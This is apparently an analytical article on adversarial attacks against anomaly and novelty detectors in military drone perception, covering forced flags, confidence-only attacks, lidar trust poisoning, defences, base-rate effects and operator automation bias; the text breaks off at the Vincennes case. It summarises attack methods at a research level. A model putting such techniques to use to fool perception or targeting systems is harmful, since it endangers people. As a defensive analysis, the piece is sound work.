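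Detectors with a mathematical guarantee have more modest results. One was guaranteed to give a safe result on 37% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of eight steps, while a comparable classifier had that guarantee on 39% against changes of four steps.

The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches. It requires a measure of distance in which the size of two changes combined never exceeds the sum of their separate sizes. Patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also doesn't limit how well a detector can recognise a new type of vehicle, because it concerns altered pictures of known objects.

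### Making novel objects look familiar

Detectors of unfamiliar objects had the same weakness. An attacker can alter the image of an unfamiliar object until the detector scores it as familiar, and the classifier then assigns the object to one of its known classes.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked detectors built on large pretrained networks. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the novel ones from CIFAR-10, which has different classes but a similar style. Before the attack, the best detector had a higher AUROC than people, who reach about 96% on this task. Fort then altered 128 novel images by at most one step per pixel.

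| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 94.7% | below 10% |

Three of the four detectors usually scored the altered novel images as more familiar than the real familiar ones. The relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust. It subtracts out an image's distance to the familiar data as a whole, so the score measures only how much closer the image is to one particular class. CLIP was the most vulnerable.

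Novel objects that look very different weren't safer. When the novel images were house numbers, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 99.4% to 34.5%.

Some researchers had already designed detectors to resist such attacks. In 2022, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested these detectors too in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and allowing changes of up to eight steps. Almost all the earlier methods did worse than guessing. Their designers had tested them with smaller changes, or had attacked the classifier and assumed that this would also test the detector.

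An attacker may not need to consider the detector. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, altered CIFAR-10 images in a single step designed only to mislead the classifier. Nine novelty detectors, set to flag 5% of ordinary images, flagged only 4–13% of the altered ones. In a sense the detectors worked correctly, because a slightly altered picture of a lorry still shows a lorry. Buyers therefore cannot rely on a novelty detector to catch manipulation as well.

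Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They studied 16 detectors that engineers can add to a trained classifier without retraining it, including softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour scores. The attacks again targeted only the classifier, and the team rated only two detectors, both based on Mahalanobis distance, as even partly robust.

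Lorenz and colleagues put attacks designed against the detector last on their testing roadmap, and don't regard resistance to them as the ultimate goal for such detectors. That is reasonable for a detector meant to notice snow or a new camera, but harder to defend for a military system meant to notice an enemy's interference.

### Forcing a flag on a familiar object

Most of this research assumes that the attacker wants to avoid a flag. Chen, Li and colleagues studied attackers who want to force one, and believed they were the first to do so for novelty detectors. In their example, a small alteration to a stop sign makes a self-driving car's detector classify the sign as unfamiliar, so the car rejects it and doesn't stop. In their example of avoiding a flag, an altered mailbox passes as familiar, and the classifier labels it a stop sign.

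To make a confidence-based detector flag a familiar object, an attacker tries to spread the object's percentages as evenly as possible across the classes. Chen and colleagues combined attacks in both directions, using changes of one step to raise suspicion of familiar images and lower it for novel ones. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack. The last row shows the team's own defence, ALOE, which applies outlier exposure to altered versions of both familiar images and outliers during training.

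| Detector | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Traffic signs, before | Traffic signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.6% | 10.3% | 98.5% | 73.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.5% | 32.5% | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Outlier exposure was the best of the three older methods on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but its performance fell sharply under attack. All the methods did better on traffic signs, perhaps because signs follow a few standard designs that differ clearly from other objects. Military vehicles covered in mud, nets and extra armour are probably less uniform and distinct, like the objects in CIFAR-10 photographs. The team altered both groups of images, so these results don't show how much of the drop in performance came from forced flags.

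Fort's paper gives one example of a forced flag. Slightly altering a picture of a crab, a subject familiar to the network, raised its Mahalanobis score from about 1,000, typical of familiar images, to about 2,800, typical of novel ones. A single picture doesn't show how often this works, but it shows that a strong detector can also mistake a familiar image for a novel one with high confidence.

### Changing the confidence but not the label

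An attacker can also change a network's confidence without changing any of its labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers confidence in correct labels and raises it in wrong ones. In one example, a network correctly labelled a tank with high confidence and, with low confidence, mislabelled a pair of binoculars as a tank. After the attack, its confidence was higher for the binoculars than for the tank.

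An attack can change a system's confidence in its classifications without changing the classifications themselves. If the system refers its least confident cases to an operator, the operator receives cases that the software had right, while the software acts on cases that it had wrong. Checking overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack, because accuracy stays the same. The changes to the image can also be smaller than in an ordinary attack, since they don't need to push it across the boundary between two classes.

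Galil and El-Yaniv tested networks that classify everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. They assumed that the attacker couldn't see inside the target network, so they computed the changes on other networks. Each pixel could change by up to 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3 steps. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Target network | Networks the attacker used | Risk before | Risk after |
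|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | same design | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| EfficientNet | different design | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | same design | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | different designs | 6.4% | 18.2% |

These networks mislabelled 22–24% of the photographs, so the risk would also be 22–24% if confidence carried no information. When the attacker's networks had the same design as the target, confidence was misleading, because the most confident predictions were wrong more often than the others. When the designs differed, confidence was still slightly informative. When the attacker had access to EfficientNet's internals, the network's average risk rose to 55%.

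The attacker has to know which answers are right, which Galil and El-Yaniv regard as a weakness of the attack. In war, though, the enemy usually knows which of its vehicles are real and which are dummies. If the enemy only wants to force referrals, it can lower the system's confidence for all its real tanks and leave everything else alone.

An enemy can also delay a perception system's output without changing it, for example by presenting a scene that makes an object detector process thousands of false candidate boxes.

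### Putting a cost on forced abstention

Research on robust abstention has largely ignored forced flags because its measure of success doesn't penalize them. Tramèr's definition, like the one Laidlaw and Feizi used, counts any abstention on an altered image as a success for the detector. A detector can therefore score well by flagging barely altered images.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in which a method called CCAT rejected only 1.8% of ordinary handwritten digits. By the usual measure, it was safe on 75.5% of digits against changes of up to 40% of the brightness range. But for 99.3% of the digits, some change of 2% or less was enough to make it reject the input, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering could have succeeded almost every time.

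Their remedy is to charge for abstaining, with a cost that falls as the change gets larger. If r is the size of the change and e is the largest change considered, one version of the cost is

(1 − r/e)ᵗ

where t sets how quickly the cost falls. With t = 1 and e = 40%, abstaining on a change of 2% costs 0.95, almost as much as a wrong answer, which costs 1. Abstaining on a change of 30% costs 0.25. For each image, the evaluation takes the most expensive result that the attacker can cause, whether it is a wrong answer or an abstention.

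The paper also shows why protection against errors can make forced abstention easier. Suppose a classifier abstains within a distance g of its boundary, as Laidlaw and Feizi's does, and an attacker can move an input by up to e. The attacker can then cause errors only on inputs less than e − g from the boundary, but can force abstentions on inputs less than e + g from it, because they only have to be pushed into the abstention zone.

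If e is 4 and g is 2, the attacker can cause errors on inputs with margins below 2 and abstentions on inputs with margins below 6. Widening the zone by raising g to 3 changes these limits to 1 and 7. A wider zone therefore protects better against wrong strikes but lets the enemy force a flag on more objects.

A penalty for handing over that shrinks as the alteration grows suits a self-driving car, because a heavily altered sign may be impossible to read, which leaves handing over to the driver as the best option. It suits air defence less well, because holding fire on a disguised missile does the same harm whether the disguise was subtle or crude.

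### Defences of the score

The 2023 paper's own defence trains the network on altered images (adversarial training) and accepts an answer only if it stays the same when the input changes slightly. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the total loss from errors and penalized abstentions by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under attacks not used in training. The gain is modest, but the team measured it with strong attacks designed to defeat the defence.

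ALOE's much better scores in the table above are for changes of only one step. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed changes of eight steps, ALOE's scores for both familiar and novel images shifted drastically. Their alternative, ATD, trains a detector against a second network that continually generates fake features of novel objects to fool it. ATD also trains on altered versions of familiar images and of real outliers. Under attack, it beat all the earlier methods by a wide margin.

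Azizmalayeri and colleagues also used a simple two-dimensional example to show that protecting a detector against one of these attacks can weaken it against the other. Training on altered familiar data widened the region that the detector accepted around the familiar examples, which makes flags harder to force. Training on altered novel data tightened that region, which makes flags harder to avoid but easier to force, so a designer has to decide which attack matters more.

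Combining detectors helps somewhat. Fort averaged the relative Mahalanobis scores of two networks, and the AUROC after a one-step attack was 78.6%, compared with about 69% for either network alone. In Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, an ensemble also resisted attacks better than a single network of the same design, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones.

A newer defence protects the confidence score itself. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) first compared six existing forms of adversarial training under the same conditions. It found that higher accuracy under attack didn't reliably make the confidence scores more useful. Some of the strongest methods made confident mistakes that a threshold would let through. With risk limited to 5%, three of them could answer only 18–26% of attacked images.

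Their own method, evidential adversarial training, is a version of the evidential methods. During training, it searches for the small changes that most disturb the network's evidence for each class, then penalizes the network for the disturbance. The team tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to eight steps and averaged the results over ordinary and attacked images. Accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. The share of images that the system accepted but misclassified, averaged over all thresholds, was 6.5% instead of 7.7%.

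Unlike the earlier methods, this one improves both measures at once. But under attack the system still mislabelled about 44% of images. The main test attacks targeted the label rather than the confidence, so they don't show how the method would cope with an attacker like Galil and El-Yaniv's. Sournac and colleagues leave object detection and video to future work.

### From edited pixels to enemy vehicles

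An enemy who wants to alter a drone's picture by one step per pixel needs access to the data between the camera and the software. Without that access, the enemy can change only the scene. Paint and printed patterns can't reliably reproduce a one-step change, because haze, sensor noise and image compression alter the pixels by more than that. A lorry's crew therefore couldn't copy the small changes in these experiments.

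Low resolution makes the attack harder still. Fort enlarged images from 32 by 32 pixels to 384 by 384 before altering them, which gave the attacker 144 times as many pixels to change. This attack lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 41.3%, but altering the images before enlarging them lowered it only to 93.1%. A distant vehicle often covers fewer than 32 by 32 pixels.

The enemy may also know little about the software. Even the version of Galil and El-Yaniv's attack that had no access to the target's internals could get the target's label for each image. People below a drone can't see what it has recognised, although they may learn something from whether it circles, leaves or attacks. They also don't know the threshold, and the drone's owner can change the threshold or the detector between missions.

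Relying on this secrecy is risky, however. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks computed on a copy of a detector, trained on different data, often worked on the original. The confidence attack did serious damage even when the attacker's networks had a different design from the target's. Developers often start from public networks that an enemy can download, and the longer a war lasts, the more likely an enemy is to recover the software from a drone that has crashed or been shot down.

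Physical attacks also don't have to be small. Researchers limit the size of a change partly so that people won't notice it, but an enemy hiding from software may not care how strange a vehicle looks to a person, as the zebra-striped trucks show. A large change to the scene can survive distance and noise that would erase a small one. But a physical pattern has to work from many viewpoints, and Shrestha and colleagues' computed decals barely outperformed ordinary ones against object detectors. The evidence on physical patches comes mostly from attacks on recognition, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the same methods would work against an anomaly detector.

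The best physical evidence on forced flags comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*. They studied self-driving vehicles that share what their lidars detect and flag any vehicle whose reports disagree with the others'. The attacker places an object on the road that one honest vehicle can't detect but its neighbours can. One design is two parallel boards with a gap between them. Laser pulses from directly behind the object pass through the gap and hit the ground, while pulses from the side hit a board, which makes the object look like a car. The system then flags the vehicle behind the object because it doesn't report the car that its neighbours detect.

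In tests that added the object to simulated and recorded scenes from two driving datasets, the attack made the defences flag or suppress the honest vehicle in up to 88% of scenarios. It reduced the average precision of the shared picture by up to 6 percentage points. The team also built full-size versions of two designs and scanned them with a real lidar on a closed road. Everything was stationary, and the laser returns had the intended pattern. The attacker needed complete knowledge of the perception software, the defence and its thresholds to design the objects, but only the approximate positions of the vehicles to use them on the road.

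In the team's countermeasure, each vehicle runs the same check on its own data and marks any doubtful regions, which the other vehicles then exclude when they assess whether its data can be trusted. This lowered the attack's success rate by 35–100%, depending on the test. A vehicle that sends false data gains little by marking a region as doubtful, because the others also ignore what it reports there. Drones that pool their observations could use a similar rule, but they would lose their shared view of the places where the enemy has put something confusing.

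Forcing a single drone to raise a flag may not require any computation. A crew can cover a lorry with a tarpaulin and branches so that it resembles nothing in the training data. None of the defences above would remove that flag, because they protect against small changes to a familiar image, and the covered lorry is unfamiliar.

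## Why most flags are false when attacks are rare

When manipulated objects are rare, most flags will be false even if no enemy is trying to force them. The hypothetical drone fleet classifies 1,200 objects an hour, of which one in 1,000 is manipulated. The detector flags 95% of manipulated objects and 2% of the rest. In an average hour, it therefore flags 1.14 of the 1.2 manipulated objects and about 24 of the other 1,198.8, so only about 4.5% of its flags are correct.

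Bayes' rule gives this share for any set of rates. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The numerator is the share of all objects that are both manipulated and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the detector flags for any reason. The table shows what happens when one rate changes and the others stay the same.

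| Change | True flags an hour | False flags an hour | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 24 | 4.5% |
| Base rate of 1 in 100 | 11.4 | 24 | 32% |
| Base rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 24 | 0.5% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.2% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 32% |
| False-alarm rate of 20% | 1.1 | 240 | 0.5% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 1.2 | 24 | 4.8% |

Detecting every attack would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a twentieth of its current value.

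A flag still raises the chance of manipulation from 0.1% to 4.5%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about one in 20,000. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they assume that a flagged object is probably manipulated because the detector catches 95% of manipulated objects.

### Axelsson's argument

The standard account of this problem in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is one in 50,000. Even if the detector catches every trace, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 means a third of alarms are false. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 98% are false.

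Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited mainly by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of attacks they expect to detect. The fleet's 2% false-alarm rate produces 21 false flags for every true one.

The network was imaginary, so Axelsson compared its requirements with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but in one large evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a US Army Research Laboratory paper, finds that it is still unclear how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

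Real alert logs broadly support the argument. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 14.4 million alerts recorded at an American supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022. Only 1,114, or 0.01%, came from successful attacks. Failed attempts caused 27%, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the software correctly matched a rule but the event had an innocent explanation. The cause of the remaining 24% was unclear.

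The share of alerts that were right is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, so it probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114. Even with so many alerts, the network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

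### Alarms in hospitals and air defence

In medical monitoring, the share of false alarms can vary widely within one system. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, raised over 31 days in five intensive care units, and found that 88.8% were false. The figure was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm, and 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient, whose heart signals were weak in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45% of the alarms.

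The American missile warning system is an extreme case. The attack it was built to detect has never come, so the base rate is zero and every alarm has been false, however good the sensors are. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 conferences held over 18 months to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached the next level, which brought in more senior officers. The causes were a falling rocket body, test data fed into the live system by mistake, a Soviet training launch and a faulty computer chip.

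Attacks were much more common in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired 46 Scud missiles into the Kuwait theatre of operations, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false missile alarms there. If every Scud had raised exactly one correct alarm, at most 43% of the alarms would have been right, compared with 4.5% for the fleet.

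The war itself also produced false alarms. Satellites watching for the heat of missile launches picked up other heat sources, which in a war include exploding bombs and flares. Patriot air-defence radars picked up stray signals from American jammers and surveillance aircraft, and reported 20 missiles that didn't exist. False alarms fell after the first eight days, and the Patriots apparently engaged no false targets after 23 January, presumably because of fixes to equipment and software. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime may therefore be wrong at the start of a war, and the actual rate may be different again a week later.

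### Taking a second look

A system can check each flagged object again and keep the flag only if the second check also finds an anomaly. If errors in the two checks are independent, the detection rate becomes 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the false-alarm rate becomes 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The fleet then raises about 1.1 true flags and 0.5 false ones an hour, so 69% of flags are correct, but the system misses about twice as many manipulated objects as it would with one check.

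The improvement depends almost entirely on false alarms being independent from one look to the next. If half of the first look's false alarms recur on the second, the fleet still raises 12 false flags an hour, and only about 8% of flags are correct. Further looks may not help. If one ordinary object in 100 has a net or marking that triggers the detector every time, those 12 false flags will remain however many looks are required.

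Neighbouring frames show the same object against the same background, in the same light and from nearly the same angle, so whatever confused the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from civilian driving data, in which a laser-based detector loses a car for three frames in a row, probably because the car is distant and black surfaces absorb laser pulses. Their tracker was 99.9% sure that the car existed. If each miss were an independent event with a 5% chance, three misses would reduce that to

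0.999 × 0.05³ / (0.999 × 0.05³ + 0.001) = 11%

When Motro and Ghosh allowed for misses that persist, the figure was 87.5%. Their example concerns missed objects, but they expect false detections to persist too, because these arise when a place's fixed features are seen from a certain angle.

Many video systems discard brief detections. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021), for instance, drops sequences of fewer than five frames as probable errors. This removes flicker and random noise but keeps a false alarm caused by a camouflage net.

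The opposite rule, which flags an object if any frame looks suspicious, can be much worse. A drone that watches a lorry for ten seconds at five frames a second captures 50 frames. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per frame and independent errors, it would flag 64% of ordinary lorries at least once. Correlation between errors lowers this figure by concentrating the false alarms on fewer lorries. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, therefore requires an explicit calculation of errors over a sequence from errors in single frames. A buyer should ask whether a quoted false-alarm rate is per frame or per object.

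#### Using a different sensor

A second look with a different kind of sensor should share fewer errors with the first. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) states that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) notes, however, that the errors of redundant neural networks need not be independent.

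Hospital data suggests how much an imperfect second check can help. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit using an optimized machine learning based approach* cites an algorithm that checks heart alarms against the patient's blood pressure. It removed 59.7% of false alarms. It also removed 9.4% of the true alarms for one type of fast heartbeat, but no other true alarms. If a second sensor removed the same share of the fleet's false flags, and no true ones, about ten false flags an hour would remain. About 11% of flags would then be correct, which is a real improvement but still far below 69%.

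Adding channels of the same kind can even mislead. Drew and colleagues describe a false alarm in which six of a patient's seven heart traces seemed to show a dangerous rhythm. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, and an activity such as brushing teeth had probably produced the pattern in the other six. A majority vote of the traces would have confirmed the alarm.

The missile warning system uses infrared satellites to detect burning rocket motors and radar to detect the missiles themselves. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that sent the combined results to other command posts randomly replaced zeros with twos in the counts of incoming missiles. Officers recognised the error within minutes, partly because the sensors' direct feeds showed no missiles. Independent sensors are of limited use if all their data passes through one component that can fail.

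### When false flags are useful or cheap

A flag that is wrong about manipulation may still be useful. Suppose six of the fleet's 24 false flags each hour show vehicles of an unknown type that analysts want to know about. About 28% of all flags would then be useful. Unfamiliar snow or a faulty camera could also be worth reporting.

But the supercomputing centre's benign triggers were also correct in a narrow sense, and its analysts could safely ignore them. The system should immediately alert an operator to something novel only if it could change a decision. Otherwise, the system can record the image for the people who retrain the software.

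Another objection is that checking a false flag may do little harm. The fleet's operators have to check about 22 flags for each manipulated object they find. The earlier strike example assigns a loss of 1 to a referral, ignoring delay, and a loss of 100 to a wrong strike, so 22 checks that prevent one wrong strike are worthwhile. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

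Studies of computer security staff disagree about how much false alarms matter. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues that found no significant effect on the operation of security centres. In a survey by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, 20 practitioners confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates and that people had to check the alarms. Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation, citing interviews in which staff attributed most "false positives" to benign triggers. (Frequent false alarms can also change how carefully operators respond to the next one.)

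Civilian driving research supports the idea that many errors do little harm. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measured errors by how much speed they would make a car lose or how much braking and steering they would require. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds the team chose for a critical error.

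The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. In the first days of the 1991 air war, Patriot batteries under automatic computer control fired 22 or 24 missiles at nothing. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, killing both crew, after its system misclassified the aircraft as a missile. Those errors led weapons to fire, whereas a false anomaly flag is more likely to make a weapon hold fire, which can be disastrous in air defence.

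### Bursts of attacks

Attacks also come in bursts, which an average does not show. Suppose the fleet meets all of a day's 29 manipulated objects in a single hour. It raises about 27 true flags and 23 false ones in that hour, so 54% are right. In the other 23 hours every flag is false, so the share of correct flags for the whole day is still 4.5%.

The number of flags can help an operator recognise such an hour. If false alarms are independent, an ordinary hour has about 24 flags and rarely more than 35, so 50 would suggest that something has changed. But false alarms also come in bursts. One patient caused 45% of the heart alarms, and the supercomputing centre had major peaks in early 2022, partly because outsiders were scanning for a newly disclosed software weakness and partly because of its own logging systems. A jump in flags on a battlefield could come from an attack or from a friendly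 convoy with new markings.

### A base rate chosen by the enemy

The base rate of manipulation in war is harder to predict from past counts than the rate of dangerous heart rhythms in a hospital, because an enemy can change it overnight. In the eastern part of the Kuwait theatre, Iraq made six Scud attacks between 20 and 26 January 1991, then none until 16 February. Peacetime trials can't supply the base rate either, because nobody is attacking.

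This undermines any fixed threshold. Suppose checking an object costs 1 and catching a manipulated one saves 50. A check is worthwhile if the chance of manipulation is above 1/50, or 2%. Let R be how many times more common a given detector score is among manipulated objects than among ordinary ones. The system should flag the object if R is greater than

(0.02 / 0.98) × (1 − b) / b

R must be above about 20 at a base rate of one in 1,000, above 2 at one in 100, and above 204 at one in 10,000. A threshold chosen for a rate of one in 1,000 produces too many flags in quiet periods and too few during a deception campaign.

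The base rate is hard to estimate from the flags alone. At the assumed rates, the fleet flags 2.09% of all objects. If mud or new camouflage raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.1%, the fleet flags 2.19%. Software still set to 2% would calculate that the number of manipulated objects had doubled. Finding the real cause requires someone to identify the flagged objects, which is often impossible in combat.

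Automatic adjustment also lets the enemy influence the threshold. A long quiet period before a surprise attack would raise it, so the system would need stronger evidence to flag the attack. The enemy could also lower it by sending many crude fakes, which would make the system flag more inputs of every kind.

Alternatively, the system could report R and leave the base rate to a commander with current intelligence. For a simple yes-or-no flag from the fleet's detector, R is 95/2, or 47.5. If the commander believes that one object in 20 is manipulated, a flagged object has a 71% chance of being manipulated. The commander's estimate may be poor, but people can see and revise it, unlike an assumption built into a threshold. R may also be wrong, because it comes from tests against known attacks and the enemy may use a new one.

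### Tests with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacked and ordinary inputs. In a test with 1,000 of each, the fleet's detector would raise 950 true flags and 20 false ones, so 98% of its flags would be right, compared with 4.5% in the field.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector judges correctly, is just as misleading. This detector scores 96.5% in the balanced test, compared with 50% for one that never raises a flag. In the fleet, it scores 98%, but the one that never raises a flag scores 99.9%.

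Rare attacks also lower the F1 score. At the detection and false-alarm rates originally reported for PercepGuard, the motion check, the score would fall from about 0.97 in a balanced test to about 0.04 if one track in 1,000 were attacked.

Balanced tests can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because the first depends only on the attacks and the second only on the normal inputs. A reader can then put both into Bayes' rule with a realistic base rate. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a single measure that includes the base rate. It is the fraction by which the detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an input is an attack. For the fleet's detector, this is 79% in a balanced test and 44% when one input in 1,000 is an attack. According to the survey, such calculations may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are.

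Verifying a low false-alarm rate also takes many ordinary inputs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 ordinary objects in a row without a false alarm. The objects must be varied. Axelsson suspected that one large evaluation of intrusion detectors had made false alarms look too rare, because the harmless traffic was the same in training and testing. Testing a drone's detector on 3,000 frames of the same ten lorries could be similarly misleading, since errors on the same lorry tend to recur.

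## How well operators judge the cases referred to them

The operators of the hypothetical drone fleet receive about 25 flags an hour, of which only about one is right. Referring cases to them improves decisions only if four conditions hold:

- the operator notices the flag and takes it seriously
- there is time to examine the case
- the operator can see something that the software couldn't use
- the operator reaches an independent judgement

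If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 66%. The deferral experiments described earlier do little to test these conditions because they used simulated experts, whose answers don't depend on what the software displays or on how many false alarms came before.

### Noticing and responding

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in 1995 with 138 students, who worked on another task while alarms sounded. Between 25% and 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true.

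An operator who did the same in the drone fleet would check about one flag in 20, chosen more or less at random, and would examine only about 4% of the manipulated objects. This is probably too pessimistic, because an operator can glance at the picture for a second or two and choose which flags deserve more time.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people perform better with an aid that is more reliable than they are alone, but not as well as they would by following it every time. They depend on the aid less as its reliability falls, but below about 75%, they may keep using it even when they would do better to ignore it.

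That threshold is a poor guide when attacks are rare. It corresponds to a d′ of 1.35, where d′ is the number of standard deviations between a detector's average scores for suspicious and ordinary inputs. More than 95% of the fleet detector's flags are false, yet its d′ is about 3.7 if its scores form two bell curves of equal width.

People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a d′ of 3, which gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. They combined its advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of people combined their judgements.

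Operators must also catch what the detector fails to flag. This requires situation awareness, usually defined as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). People who only watch a machine work tend to lose this awareness. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simulated cockpit while software monitored the engine gauges. They noticed 33% of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability varied. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task.

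The experiment measured missed faults, which are only a sign of lost awareness, but it suggests that a consistently reliable detector could make a busy operator worse at spotting the attacks that the detector misses.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. It can mean following wrong advice or failing to act because no alert appeared. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an aid despite evidence that it is reliable.

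*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

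People's reliance on the AI system first rose and then fell as their background in AI increased. Those with the least background changed their answers after 20% of the system's recommendations. The figure peaked at 25% for those with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People switched more often when the task was hard, and less often if they had done well during practice.

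Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is a follow-up that analyses right and wrong advice separately. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which the visible features settled the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

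Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Training may explain this difference, but the study can't prove it, because the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public.

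Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. They counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, apparently including people whose first answer already agreed with it. Only about half the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials would mean rejecting nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is implausible.

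### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed the airliner climbing, but crew members had told the captain it was descending towards the ship.

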